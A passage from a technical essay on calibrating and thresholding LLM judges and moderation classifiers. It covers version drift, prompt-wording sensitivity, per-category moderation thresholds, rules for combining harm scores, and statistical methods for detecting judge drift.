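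*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of LLM essay graders, tests more directly how much calibration can correct. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The study isn't about safety either, but a pass mark works like a threshold, and the essays already had human scores.

In all five comparisons between an older and a newer model, harshness changed by more than chance could explain:

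| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The direction varied even within one family, as Sonnet became more lenient and then much harsher. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 mid-year would have seen its students' average fall by 133 points even if their writing hadn't changed.

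Correlation with human scores would not have revealed these differences. It was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges, even though their average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points. Adding a constant to every score changes neither correlation nor AUROC, which is why AUROC also did not reveal the changes in Shire and Kim's probes.

Sunkavalli then set a pass mark of 600 and looked at Nova Lite, which scored essays 148 points below the human reference on average. Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Adding back the average difference, estimated from 100 human-scored anchors, cut these false fails to 10%. But false passes rose from 1% to 16%, so the judge still got 26% of all essays wrong. Calibration removed its harshness but didn't improve its ranking of the essays, and its scores had the lowest correlation with human scores of the 12 judges.

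Most of the benefit came from the first 10 anchors. Averaged over the judges, the typical error was 191 points without calibration, 167 with 10 anchors and 160 with 100. More anchors would have added little, because most of the remaining error was disagreement about individual essays. Some of that error may be in the human scores, which came from public essay-correction websites that don't identify who marked each essay.

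The same design can detect a new version with few essays. If both versions score the same 20 essays, the operator can average the 20 differences and test whether that average is further from zero than chance would explain. Sunkavalli estimates that this check would catch each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Twenty essays are enough for these shifts because differences in quality between essays cancel out. Individual differences between versions had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, so the average over 20 essays has a standard error of about 11 to 23 points. That error is too large to reliably detect the 19-point shift in Opus, which would take about 100 essays.

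### The limits of a score mapping

A mapping can fail because of its anchors, even before any change of order comes into it. For Gemma, Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line to 24 anchors. The old version had given all of them scores between 6 and 8, which was too narrow a range to determine the slope. The fitted line was

$$\text{new score} = 2.5 \times \text{old score} - 11.7$$

which would convert an old score of 4 to −1.7. On proposals outside the anchor set, the average gap between versions had been only 0.06 SD, and the mapping increased it to 0.74.

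Anchors chosen to be clearly good or bad can also give the wrong correction for ordinary items. For Qwen, the line fitted on 24 anchors overcorrected, turning a gap of 0.18 SD into one of 0.20 SD in the opposite direction. Lines fitted on random samples of 80 ordinary proposals typically removed 81% of the average gap. A safety team can likewise use random traffic to fit the harmless part of the scale, but not the harmful part.

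Subtracting the average difference between judge versions does little to correct individual proposals' scores. Even a line fitted on all the ordinary proposals removed less than 8% of the variation in how much each score changed. Zhang and Yang take this as evidence that the upgrades changed more than the scale, which is convincing for Gemma but less so for Qwen. When they reran both versions, Gemma's changes on individual proposals correlated at 0.81 with those in the first run, so most of them were real. Qwen's correlated at only 0.25, so much of the remaining variation was random. Averaging several runs would reduce that random variation for Qwen but would not remove Gemma's reordering.

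A judge's harshness can also depend on the quality of what it scores, and a mapping that adds the same constant to every score can't correct for that. Sunkavalli's judges were harsher on better essays in two of four sets of English essays, and more lenient on better essays in another. A curved mapping can correct this within one set, but the same curve would make scores less accurate on a set with the opposite pattern.

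Finally, a mapping that keeps scores in order can't change which items are at the top of a list. If reviewers always read the 1% of conversations with the highest scores, calibrating the scores changes nothing about their work. Temperature scaling also leaves verdicts at a fixed 0.5 threshold unchanged, because it divides the gap between the two label logits by a positive constant, which can't change the gap's sign. When *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) applied it to six general-purpose LLMs acting as content moderators, their calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 and no verdict changed. To benefit from the better probabilities, the operator also has to move the threshold, for instance to the cut-off given by the cost rule.

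### Rewording the judge's prompt

The evidence on prompts comes mostly from safety tests, which show that small edits can affect results as much as a new judge model. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each one to classify the same answers from six LLMs to 400 harmful requests. Depending on the prompt, it labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful.

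Some of the prompts differed in method, such as whether the judge had to break an answer into separate claims, but most of the variation came from wording alone. When the system prompt asked the judge to "assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation", it labelled 20.3% of DeepSeek's answers harmful. When the prompt said "determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric", it labelled 37.5% harmful, nearly twice as many, which few people would expect from the change in wording.

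Most of the variation came from copyright requests. The share of answers labelled harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points for copyright, but by 5.4 points or less for every other category. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the set, so they account for about 10 of the roughly 12 points by which the average across all six LLMs varied. For chemical and biological requests, the share varied by 4.3 points, which is large relative to an average of 5.5%. Even so, the roughly 12-point overall variation overstates how unstable the judge was on the most dangerous content.

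Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell which prompt's verdicts were right. The judge also gave verdicts instead of scores, so stricter wording in effect lowered a hidden threshold.

Hu did have labels, and tested smaller and older models. In one test, Hu reworded the policy. In another, Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". Each cell gives the false-positive rate followed by recall:

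| Judge | Test set | Original prompt | Reworded policy | Letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | XSTest | 97%, 100% | 49%, 99% | 33%, 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | XSTest | 21%, 100% | 24%, 100% | 16%, 97% |
| OLMo 2 7B | WildGuard | 5%, 67% | 17%, 76% | 31%, 91% |
| Gemma 2 9B | WildGuard | 25%, 88% | 30%, 93% | 6%, 70% |

Rewording the judge prompt halved Llama's false-positive rate, with almost no loss of recall, on XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Qwen's results hardly changed. A prompt edit that barely affects one judge can therefore substantially change another's results.

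Swapping the letters made OLMo flag more and Gemma flag less, so both models seem to favour one letter or position regardless of the content. An operator can reduce this bias by asking the question in both orders and averaging the gap between the two logits. If the bias adds a constant to the gap, averaging cancels it.

Prompt changes can also alter the order of items. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) tested seven models that read images and text. Each model classified inputs as safe or unsafe using 15 prompts that were worded differently but kept the same task and labels, and each score was calculated from the two label logits. For a typical input, the scores from the 15 prompts had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. An input that scored 0.6 with one wording could easily score 0.4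 or 0.8 with another.

That spread could occur without any change in the order of the scores. If a new wording added the same amount to every logit gap, scores in the middle of the scale would move much more than scores near 0 or 1, and a mapping could undo the shift. But for two of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B, the prompt with the best probability estimates on the training data ranked unsafe inputs below safe ones more often than not. Its AUROC was 0.43 for one model and 0.37 for the other. Its probability estimates were the best because its many mistakes were less confident than those of other prompts. No threshold would make such a prompt useful, so an operator choosing between prompts should check their ranking as well as their calibration.

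The effect of a prompt also depends on the model version. In Zhang and Yang's study of research proposals, rewording the rubric partly fixed the collapsed Mistral judge but barely affected the old version. On the anchors, the share of items to which the collapsed judge gave its most common score fell from 90% to 65%. Zhang and Yang also added a list of background facts to the Qwen judges' prompt, which narrowed the gap between the old and new versions from 0.32 to 0.24 SD. A list of irrelevant facts in the same format narrowed it to 0.15 SD. An operator who edits the prompt after testing a new model therefore has to test the model and prompt together again.

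Averaging over several wordings of the judge's prompt makes scores less dependent on any one of them. In Weng and colleagues' tests, the average of all 15 prompts gave better probability estimates than the best single prompt in 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Averaging three prompts gave about 60% of the improvement that all 15 gave over a typical single prompt. With labelled data, however, a single well-chosen and calibrated prompt did better than the calibrated average for all seven models on the benchmark that supplied the labels, and it used a fifteenth of the computation. On a second benchmark, the calibrated average did better for six of the seven.

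Neither method kept the false-positive rate fixed on the second benchmark. Weng and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% rate on the first benchmark's training data. For uncalibrated scores, the rate was 5.4% to 6.0% on that benchmark's test data and 16% to 17% on the second benchmark. With calibration, the rate on the second benchmark was 17% for the average of 15 prompts and nearly 20% for the single prompt.

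## Whether scores for different harms can share a threshold

Most safety filters check for several types of harm and score each one separately. OpenAI's moderation model, for example, returns 13 scores for every text. The simplest policy is to apply one threshold, such as 0.8, to all of them, but the same score may call for very different responses for hate and self-harm.

### Why equal scores can mean different risks

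Different base rates are enough to make the same score mean different things for hate and self-harm. Suppose an operator calibrated both scores on test sets in which half the items were harmful, so 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that an item is harmful. On a platform where 1 in 100 messages is hateful and 1 in 1,000 concerns self-harm, Elkan's correction turns 0.8 into a 3.9% chance of hate and a 0.4% chance of self-harm. If the operator considers a missed self-harm message about ten times as bad, both scores justify the same action, but only because the difference in severity happens to offset the difference in base rates.

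The labels also define harm differently. OpenAI counts hateful content about chess players as harassment, because its hate category covers only protected groups. Its self-harm/intent category covers people who say they are hurting themselves or plan to, so a high score is more a reason to offer help than to block. Public benchmarks also differ in what they count as harmful. In one of the seven that Hu combined, any immoral action is a violation. In another, Hu counted a statement as toxic if people had rated it 4 or 5 out of 5, and dropped those rated 3. A judge will probably look more accurate without these borderline statements than it would on live traffic.

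A judge can also be harsh on one criterion and generous on another. In the telecom conversations that Singh and colleagues studied, GPT-4.1's average score for efficient use of turns was within 20% of the human annotator's. Its average for reaching the customer's goal despite speech-recognition errors was nearly six times the annotator's, while its average for the safety of irreversible actions was far below the annotator's, so no single score mapping could correct all three.

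Pooling the categories can hide such errors. If a score of 0.8 means a 95% chance of harm for hate and a 65% chance for self-harm, and the two are equally common, the judge looks perfectly calibrated overall. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) therefore argues for checking calibration on each subset that a decision depends on. One model in its tests had a calibration error of 3.4% on a safety dataset and 29% on a set of scientific documents.

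Another weakness of severity scores is that they can be in the right order without having equal steps between them. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) compared OpenAI's self-harm scores with a psychiatrist's ratings of 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. The psychiatrist used four levels: a general mention of suicide, passive thoughts, active planning and an attempt. The step from passive thoughts to planning matters more than the one before it because it changes the appropriate response from scheduled follow-up to prompt evaluation.

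Krishnan and colleagues chose cut-offs by hand, such as 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70, and found that no fixed cut-off cleanly separated neighbouring levels. The better of their two methods separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones with an F1 of 86.0, but flagging every post would have scored 78.7 because 65% of the posts were in the higher levels. Averaged over all four levels, F1 was only 39.5. On 405 single-sentence statements written by clinicians, F1 for the two-way split fell to between 40 and 43, because the scores put too many mild statements in the higher levels. Even for one type of harm, a threshold may therefore not transfer from long posts to short ones.

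### Accuracy by category

In June 2026, OpenAI published accuracy figures for each category, from tests it had run in September 2024. Each figure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every possible threshold. A perfect judge has an area of 1.

| Broad category | Area | Narrower categories | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 | Involving minors | 0.872 |
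| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Intent | 0.826 |
| | | Instructions | 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening | 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening | 0.711 |
| Illicit | 0.747 | Violent | 0.725 |

Every narrower category has a smaller area than its broad category. This may be partly because violations in the narrower categories are rarer. A judge that guesses at random has an area equal to the base rate, so it would get 0.5 on a test set where half the items are violations and 0.05 where 5% are. OpenAI doesn't say how common violations were in each category, so the 0.637 for threatening harassment may be due as much to the rarity of violations as to a weak model. Either way, an operator can't expect one threshold to give the same precision and recall for sexual content and for threatening harassment.

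These figures cover only text. For an image without text, the model returns a score of 0 in seven of the 13 categories, including sexual content involving minors, because it doesn't support images in those categories. These zeros mean the image wasn't checked for those harms, so any rule that combines scores should leave them out instead of treating them as safe.

Other judges also perform unevenly across harms. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models and moderation services on policies from eight domains. Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 of 81.6 on cybersecurity but 13.8 on code generation, where its recall was 7.5%. Its default threshold may have been much too high for code, or it may have ranked the items badly; F1 doesn't show which. Compared with Llama Guard 2, it did better on messaging platforms (61.2 against 49.7) and much worse on one group of workplace policies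 (27.4 against 52.5). A new version can therefore require a lower threshold for one harm and a higher one for another.

Sometimes changing the threshold doesn't help. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested image moderation systems at an aggressive and a conservative threshold. The systems detected almost no stereotypes at either one.

### What OpenAI discloses about its thresholds

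OpenAI's service returns an overall flag, a flag for each category and the 13 scores. Neither its guide nor its June information sheet gives the score at which a category's flag turns on. OpenAI suggests using the overall flag for a first decision and the scores for logging, routing and human review. It advises against using the scores to block content automatically.

Published outputs narrow the range of possible thresholds. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, a forum version of its 2024 announcement, includes a sample in which the model flags threatening harassment at 0.63 but not harassment at 0.30. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on the same forum, a developer reports an image flagged for violence at 0.35. Another thread, *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, describes a Portuguese message flagged for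 violence at 0.356, probably because the words for clocking in can also mean beating someone.

The threshold for violence was therefore at most 0.35 in these cases, well below the 0.5 that a developer might assume. But the cases don't prove that OpenAI uses different thresholds for different categories, since a single threshold between 0.30 and 0.35 would fit them all. An operator can learn more by finding the highest unflagged score and the lowest flagged score for each category in its own logs.

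The announcement also says that OpenAI designed the new scores to represent the probability of a violation. OpenAI's earlier documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, warned that scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". If the new scores were calibrated in every category, a score of 0.8 would at least mean the same chance of a violation for hate as for self-harm, on traffic like OpenAI's test data.

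The sample output gives reason for doubt. OpenAI defines threatening harassment as harassment that also includes violence or serious harm, so it can't be more probable than harassment. Yet in the sample, threatening harassment scores 0.63 and harassment scores 0.30. A developer who replied to the announcement also posted a higher score for threatening harassment (0.92) than for harassment (0.89). OpenAI's labellers may have put threats only in the narrower category, but the published definitions don't include that rule.

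When the same developer compared the old and new models, the harassment score rose from 0.46 to 0.89, while the graphic violence score fell from 0.46 to 0.18. This is only one example, but no single mapping from old scores to new ones could turn 0.46 into both 0.89 and 0.18, so an operator that replaces its judge should fit a separate mapping for each category.

### How false positives add up

A filter that acts when any category crosses its threshold has more false positives than any one category does. If 13 categories each flag 1% of harmless items, and their errors are independent, the share of harmless items with at least one flag is

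$$1 - 0.99^{13} = 12.2\%$$

In the running example, that would be about 122,000 false flags instead of 9,990. The total depends on how much the errors overlap, ranging from 1% if all 13 categories flag the same harmless items to 13% if no item gets more than one flag. OpenAI's categories overlap by definition, since a threat can count as both violence and threatening harassment, so the total for a filter like this is probably below 12.2%. The operator can measure it by counting the harmless items with at least one flag.

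Dividing the 1% target equally among the 13 categories gives each a false-positive rate of 0.077% and keeps the total at or below 1% however the errors overlap. If every category had a judge as good as the one in the running example, each threshold would rise from 54.9 to 67.5 and recall would fall from 80% to 50%. Where errors overlap, these thresholds are stricter than necessary, and the operator can lower them until the measured total reaches 1%.

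The method needs at least 1,299 harmless items, but the same items can serve all 13 categories. The false-flag rate can differ between categories, so an operator could accept more false flags for self-harm and fewer for harassment if that prevents more serious harm.

### Four ways to combine scores

In one example, a student writes a message that insults some classmates and then hints at suicide. A judge scores it from 0 to 100 for four types of harm, and the operator has estimated the chance of harm at each score. A false flag counts as a loss of 1.

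| Harm | Score | Own threshold | Chance of harm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 70 | 80 | 4% | 5 |
| Hate | 15 | 75 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Sexual content | 5 | 85 | 0.1% | 5 |
| Self-harm | 45 | 40 | 2% | 100 |

The result depends on how the operator combines the scores:

| Rule | Result | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average, threshold of 60 | 34, no flag | One scale for all harms, with equal steps |
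| Maximum, threshold of 60 | 70, flag for harassment | Equal scores are equally serious |
| Separate thresholds | Flag for self-harm | Scores are in the right order within each harm |
| Expected cost | 2.2 if allowed, 0.94 if flagged; flag mainly for self-harm | Calibrated scores and agreed costs |

**An average** lets low scores offset a dangerous one. Self-harm has a weight of 25%, so even a score of 100 would add only 25 points, too few to reach the threshold alone. LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, the documentation for a tool that checks requests and answers, describes a filter of this kind. The judge gives each criterion a score and a pass or fail, but the filter uses only the weighted total and by default blocks anything below 80. If an operator gave safety a weight of 20%, an answer with 0 for safety and 100 for everything else would score exactly 80 and get through.

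Averages also depend on how many points separate the levels. On a scale from 0 to 3, an item that scores 2 for both hate and self-harm has a higher average than one that scores 0 and 3. If the operator makes the top level worth 10 points instead of 3, the second item has the higher average, even though the order of the levels hasn't changed.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. Suppose a judge's violence score averages 80 for violent items and 10 for others, while its self-harm score averages 40 for self-harm items and 20 for others. The gaps are 70 and 20, so violence has 3.5 times as much influence on the average of the two scores. The obvious remedy is to rescale the scores until the gaps are equal.

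Fan and colleagues tried this with true labels, on rubrics for training language models. In one dataset, the share of answer groups that a judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. One reason is that stretching a criterion's small gap also magnifies its noise. Limiting how much any one criterion can add to the difference between two answers worked better. Such a limit would be risky in a safety filter, where one extreme score is often the reason to act.

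Multiplying scores reduces the offsetting. *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2025), a textbook chapter, notes that with multiplication an option must do reasonably well on every criterion, and a score near zero on one can disqualify it. The operator would first subtract each danger score from 100 to get a safety score. If the student's message had scored 99 for self-harm, the average danger would be only 47, while multiplying the safety scores (using a geometric mean) would give a danger score of 78. At the actual self-harm score of 45, multiplying gives 40, which is still too low to flag the message.

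**The maximum** avoids dilution, because a harmless score in one category can't lower a high score in another. Ding and colleagues used it as the final score in the rubric for FlexGuard's training data. Mozilla.ai's documentation for *OpenAI moderation* describes a tool that takes the maximum of OpenAI's scores. But the maximum compares scores across harms directly, so it flags the student's message for harassment. A reviewer who handles harassment might dismiss the message without noticing the hint at suicide.

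The choice between an average and a maximum matters less when the scores measure the same harm. Krishnan and colleagues tried both on OpenAI's self-harm scores. F1 over the four levels was 39.5 with a weighted average and 37.7 with the maximum.

**Separate thresholds** don't require scores for different harms to be comparable. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* gives sample code that blocks whatever OpenAI flags and adds a check for violence scores above 0.5. If OpenAI flags violence at 0.35 or lower, the added check never catches anything new, and operators can't tell whether this is the case when the threshold is undisclosed. Separate thresholds also ignore combined risk, since a conversation that scores just below all four would pass.

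NEWS2 combines a total score with a separate rule for each vital sign. A patient with a pulse of 135 and otherwise normal readings scores only 3 in total, but the 3 for pulse still triggers a review by the medical team. So normal readings can't cancel an extreme one, though a single extreme reading gets a milder response than a total of 5.

It is uncertain how much the extra rule helps. *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high* (2015) compared patients with the same total, with and without a 3 on a single vital sign, and concluded that the total was the better guide to risk. Adding scores for vital signs makes sense because they all help predict whether a patient will deteriorate. Hate and self-harm scores don't predict a common outcome, so the study is weak evidence for adding them.

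**Expected loss** gives different harms a common unit. The operator multiplies the chance of each harm by the loss from missing it, then adds the results. For the student's message, self-harm contributes 2.0 of the 2.2 total. The loss from flagging the message is at most 1, so the system flags it. Several small risks can add up, but a low score never reduces the total.

The result depends on how well the operator sets the penalty for missing each harm. If the operator had set the penalty for missing self-harm at 30 instead of 100, the total would be about 0.8 and the message would pass. The method also needs enough labelled examples of every harm to calibrate each score, and these will be hardest to get for the rarest harms.

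### When one impression colours every score

All of these rules work less well if the judge doesn't assess each harm separately. Raters often let an overall impression influence every sub-score, which researchers call halo. A judge might give a disturbing message higher scores for hate, violence and self-harm alike.

Sunkavalli measured halo in LLM essay graders as the correlation that remains between sub-scores after accounting for essay quality and judge harshness. When six judges scored all five criteria in one call, the median correlation was 0.31. Scoring each criterion in a separate call cut it to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgments in its main tests partly to avoid this problem.

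It is unclear whether LLM judges show more of a halo effect than people do. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that some judges did, but a comparison in which judges and trained humans scored the same traits on the same essays suggested that the judges showed less.

Halo makes a safety filter's category labels less useful, because a flag for hate may reflect violent language instead. It also makes false positives overlap. Separate calls should reduce both effects, so the total false-positive rate may rise towards the 12.2% expected if errors were independent. An operator who switches to separate calls needs to set the thresholds again and pay for 13 calls per conversation instead of one.

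### Harms that an operator won't trade off

Some developers of multi-criterion judges let a safety failure override all other criteria. In *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for AI clinicians, one critical safety error sets the whole score to zero. *MoveBench* (2026), which tests health and sports coaching, has its judges assess safety separately and recommends reporting how often safety overrides the score. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer AI agents, is less strict. It penalizes breaking a non-negotiable rule in one dimension of the rubric, but the total is a weighted average, so other dimensions can partly offset the penalty.

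A poorly designed veto can lower an answer's overall score when its safety score rises. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) averages three scores unless the safety score is at or below a cut-off, in which case the safety score becomes the result. With a cut-off of 2, an answer that scores 2 on safety and 1 on each of the other two measures gets a 2. Raising its safety score to 3 would lower the result to 1.7. Using the lower of the average and the safety score would avoid this.

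The case for vetoes is that people can agree that an answer should never help someone build a weapon, even if they disagree on what weight to give that harm. An invented weight can look precise while hiding the disagreement, and a small change to it can reverse a decision, as with the student's message. Weights are also the wrong tool for such a rule because, as *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out, vetoes and strict priorities need a different specification from weights in a sum.

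The case for a common scale is that separate thresholds already imply how bad a missed message is, relative to a false flag, for each harm. An operator who acts at a 1% chance of hate and a 0.1% chance of self-harm is treating a missed hate message as 99 times as bad as a false flag, and a missed self-harm message as 999 times as bad. If the operator considers the two harms equally serious, lowering the hate threshold slightly and raising the self-harm one would catch more harm with the same number of false flags. Writing these ratios down helps operators notice such mistakes.

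Strict priorities are also hard to apply to uncertain scores. If self-harm always came before hate, reviewers would have to read every conversation with even a tiny chance of self-harm before reading any hateful ones. To avoid that, the operator has to decide what chance of self-harm is too small to count.

A veto works best as a rule about what happens after the judge has found a harm. An operator can decide that no amount of helpfulness makes up for instructions for a biological weapon, and enforce that decision with a separate threshold for that harm. But the judge will sometimes be wrong, so the operator still has to decide how many harmless biology questions to block to catch each additional dangerous one.

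## How drift is detected, traced to its cause and acted on

When a filter's scores change, the judge may have changed (judge drift) or the conversations may have (traffic drift), and each needs a different response. An operator therefore has to detect the change, find its cause and decide whether to move the threshold.

### The population stability index

Lenders usually check for such changes with the population stability index (PSI). They divide the score scale into bands and compare the share of applicants in each band now (actual) with the share when they built the model (expected):

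$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{\text{bands}} (\text{actual} - \text{expected}) \times \ln\frac{\text{actual}}{\text{expected}}$$

A band adds to the index whether its share rises or falls, so changes can't cancel out. The index also doesn't use outcomes, so a lender can calculate it without waiting a year or more to see who defaults.

By custom, an index below 0.10 requires no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for an investigation, and one above 0.25 may require the lender to rebuild the model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these limits to an example Lewis gave in 1994 and calls them arbitrary. Many lenders still rely on them. According to Real World Data Science's *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* (2026), most credit teams treat the index as an exact number, although every sample contains random variation.

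The index can mislead a safety team badly because a filter flags only a small share of traffic. Suppose the top band in this table contains everything at or above the threshold:

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Contribution to index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 85% | 0.003 |
| Middle | 8% | 10% | 0.004 |
| Flagged | 2% | 5% | 0.027 |

The index is only 0.035, so a team using the customary limits would do nothing, even though flags have risen to two and a half times their earlier level. If the other bands shrank in proportion, flags would have to more than quadruple before the index reached 0.10. In the running example, which has one band for flagged conversations and one for the rest, flags could rise from 10,790 to about 65,000 before the index reached that level.

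It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a high index means the number of flags has changed. If the shares of scores in three bands go from 50%, 48% and 2% to 25%, 73% and 2%, the index is 0.28, but the number of flags is the same.

Sample size also affects the index. Potgieter and colleagues simulated it with ten bands. With 50 borrowers and no shift, it reached 0.25 in 24% of trials. With 500 borrowers and a real shift, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of trials. They count this as a failure to detect the shift, but the shift's true index was 0.10, which, under the customary limits, calls only for an investigation.

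They propose that lenders instead choose the largest change they can tolerate in any one band, such as five percentage points, and use a test that accounts for sample size. The tolerance can't exceed the expected share of the smallest band. For a filter that normally flags 1.1% of traffic, the largest permitted tolerance, 1.1 percentage points, would still allow flags to double, so a safety team would need a much smaller one.

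### Watching the scores near the threshold

A safety team should therefore track the flag rate, along with the share of conversations that score just below the threshold. In the running example, about 12,800 conversations score between 50 and 54.9, and 79 of them are harmful. An increase in this group could be an early sign that attackers have learned to stay under the threshold. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for updating toxicity filters, similarly adds separate monitors for borderline cases and likely misses, because these can increase while the overall mix of text barely changes.

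The team also has to know how much the flag rate varies by chance. With a million conversations and 10,790 flags, chance rarely changes the number of flags by more than 2%. With 10,000 conversations and about 108 flags, a 19% change would not be unusual. The normal variation is larger if a few heavy users account for many of the flags.

More sophisticated tests of the whole score distribution can still miss shifts that affect a small share of traffic. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In a simulation, shifted items had to make up 20% of traffic before this monitor detected them at least 80% of the time. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4% but took about 930 items to detect the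 shift. In the running example, even 4% of traffic would be 40,000 conversations, or 40 times the service's usual number of harmful ones.

Ordinary variety in traffic can also set off a monitor. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five kinds of source, including code and creative writing, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. An operator should therefore set alarm limits using traffic as varied as its own. Leong also stresses that these tests measured how well the monitor detects changes in scores, not losses in accuracy.

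### Why the flag rate doesn't reveal the cause

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. They use a formula that also applies to a filter's flags:

$$\text{flag rate} = \text{recall} \times \text{base rate} + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})$$

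A change in any of the three quantities on the right changes the flag rate. In the running example, very different events could double the number of flags to about 21,500:

| What changed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The judge scores every conversation 4.3 points higher | 87% | 4.0% |
| Harmless conversations look more suspicious and score 4.3 points higher | 80% | 3.7% |
| Harmful conversations rise from 1,000 to 14,600 | 80% | 54% |

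Reviewers who read 100 flags would easily recognise the surge in harm. But they couldn't tell whether the judge had become harsher or harmless traffic had started to look more suspicious, because precision is about the same in both cases.

An operator can't reliably infer the base rate from the flag rate. With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, a flag rate of 1.079% gives the correct base rate of 0.1%. If the operator believed the false-positive rate was 1.1%, the same calculation would give a negative base rate.

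A steady flag rate doesn't show that a filter is still catching harm. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) points out that harm that gets past a filter looks like ordinary allowed traffic, so it doesn't change the number of blocks.

To separate judge drift from traffic drift, the operator has to hold one of them constant. When an alert fires at Pinterest, staff rerun the LLM labeller on the same items and send the most influential positives to experts. An operator using this check to detect judge drift should include items from before the alert, because a judge that changed last week will give this week's items similar scores both times.

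### Anchors in the stream

Checks such as rescoring 20 essays with both versions work when the operator knows that an upgrade is coming. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a continuous test for changes that nobody announces. Li's work concerns quality, not safety. A company has a strong LLM judge score a sample of its product's answers, and a main monitor raises an alarm if the scores fall. The anchors then help determine whether the product or the judge is responsible:

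1. Before monitoring starts, the company sets aside 200 items with human labels. The judge scores them all, which gives a baseline for the gap between its scores and the labels.
2. At every fifth position in the stream, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor.
3. The new gap updates an evidence score. If the evidence score reaches a limit, the anchors raise an alarm.
4. A rule combines the anchors' alarm with the main monitor's and gives a verdict of "none", "system" or "judge".

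Scores and labels run from 0 to 1, and Li rescales each gap as $g = (\text{judge} - \text{human} + 1)/2$, so 0.5 means agreement. The evidence that the judge has become harsher starts at 1, and each anchor multiplies it by

$$1 + \lambda\,(g_0 - g)$$

where $g_0$ is the baseline gap and $\lambda$ is a stake that depends only on earlier anchors. If $g_0$ is 0.5 and the stake is 1, a gap of 0.4 multiplies the evidence by 1.1, and a gap of 0.6 multiplies it by 0.9. Another evidence score, with the sign reversed, looks for a more lenient judge.

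If the judge hasn't changed, these multipliers average 1, like the returns on a fair bet. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. Li tracks five measures of quality in two directions each, which gives ten evidence scores. With a limit of 100 for each, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%, however often the company checks. A filter with one safety score would need only two evidence scores, so a limit of 20 would give the same 10% bound.

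The usual rolling test compares recent gaps with the baseline after every new anchor. It allows a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, so repeating it makes at least one false alarm more likely. In Li's experiments on assistant answers, the rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the evidence scores.

The verdict depends on which alarms occur and when:

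- **None:** neither the anchors nor the main monitor raises an alarm.
- **Judge:** the anchors raise an alarm, and the main monitor hasn't raised one more than $W$ items earlier.
- **System:** the main monitor raises an alarm, and the anchors don't raise one within the next $W$ items.

A worse product can't affect the anchors, because their text and labels are fixed, so apart from false alarms, only a change in the judge can set them off. The waiting period $W$ is necessary because a harsher judge also lowers the scores in the main monitor, which may react before the anchors do. In a safety filter, "system" would correspond to a change in traffic.

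### How well the anchors worked

Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 assistant answers, with the change coming after the first 300. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the anchors detected the change in all 60 runs, and the method never attributed it to the product. This second result isn't strong evidence that the method avoids false attributions, because the new judge was more lenient and the main monitor reacts only to falling scores.

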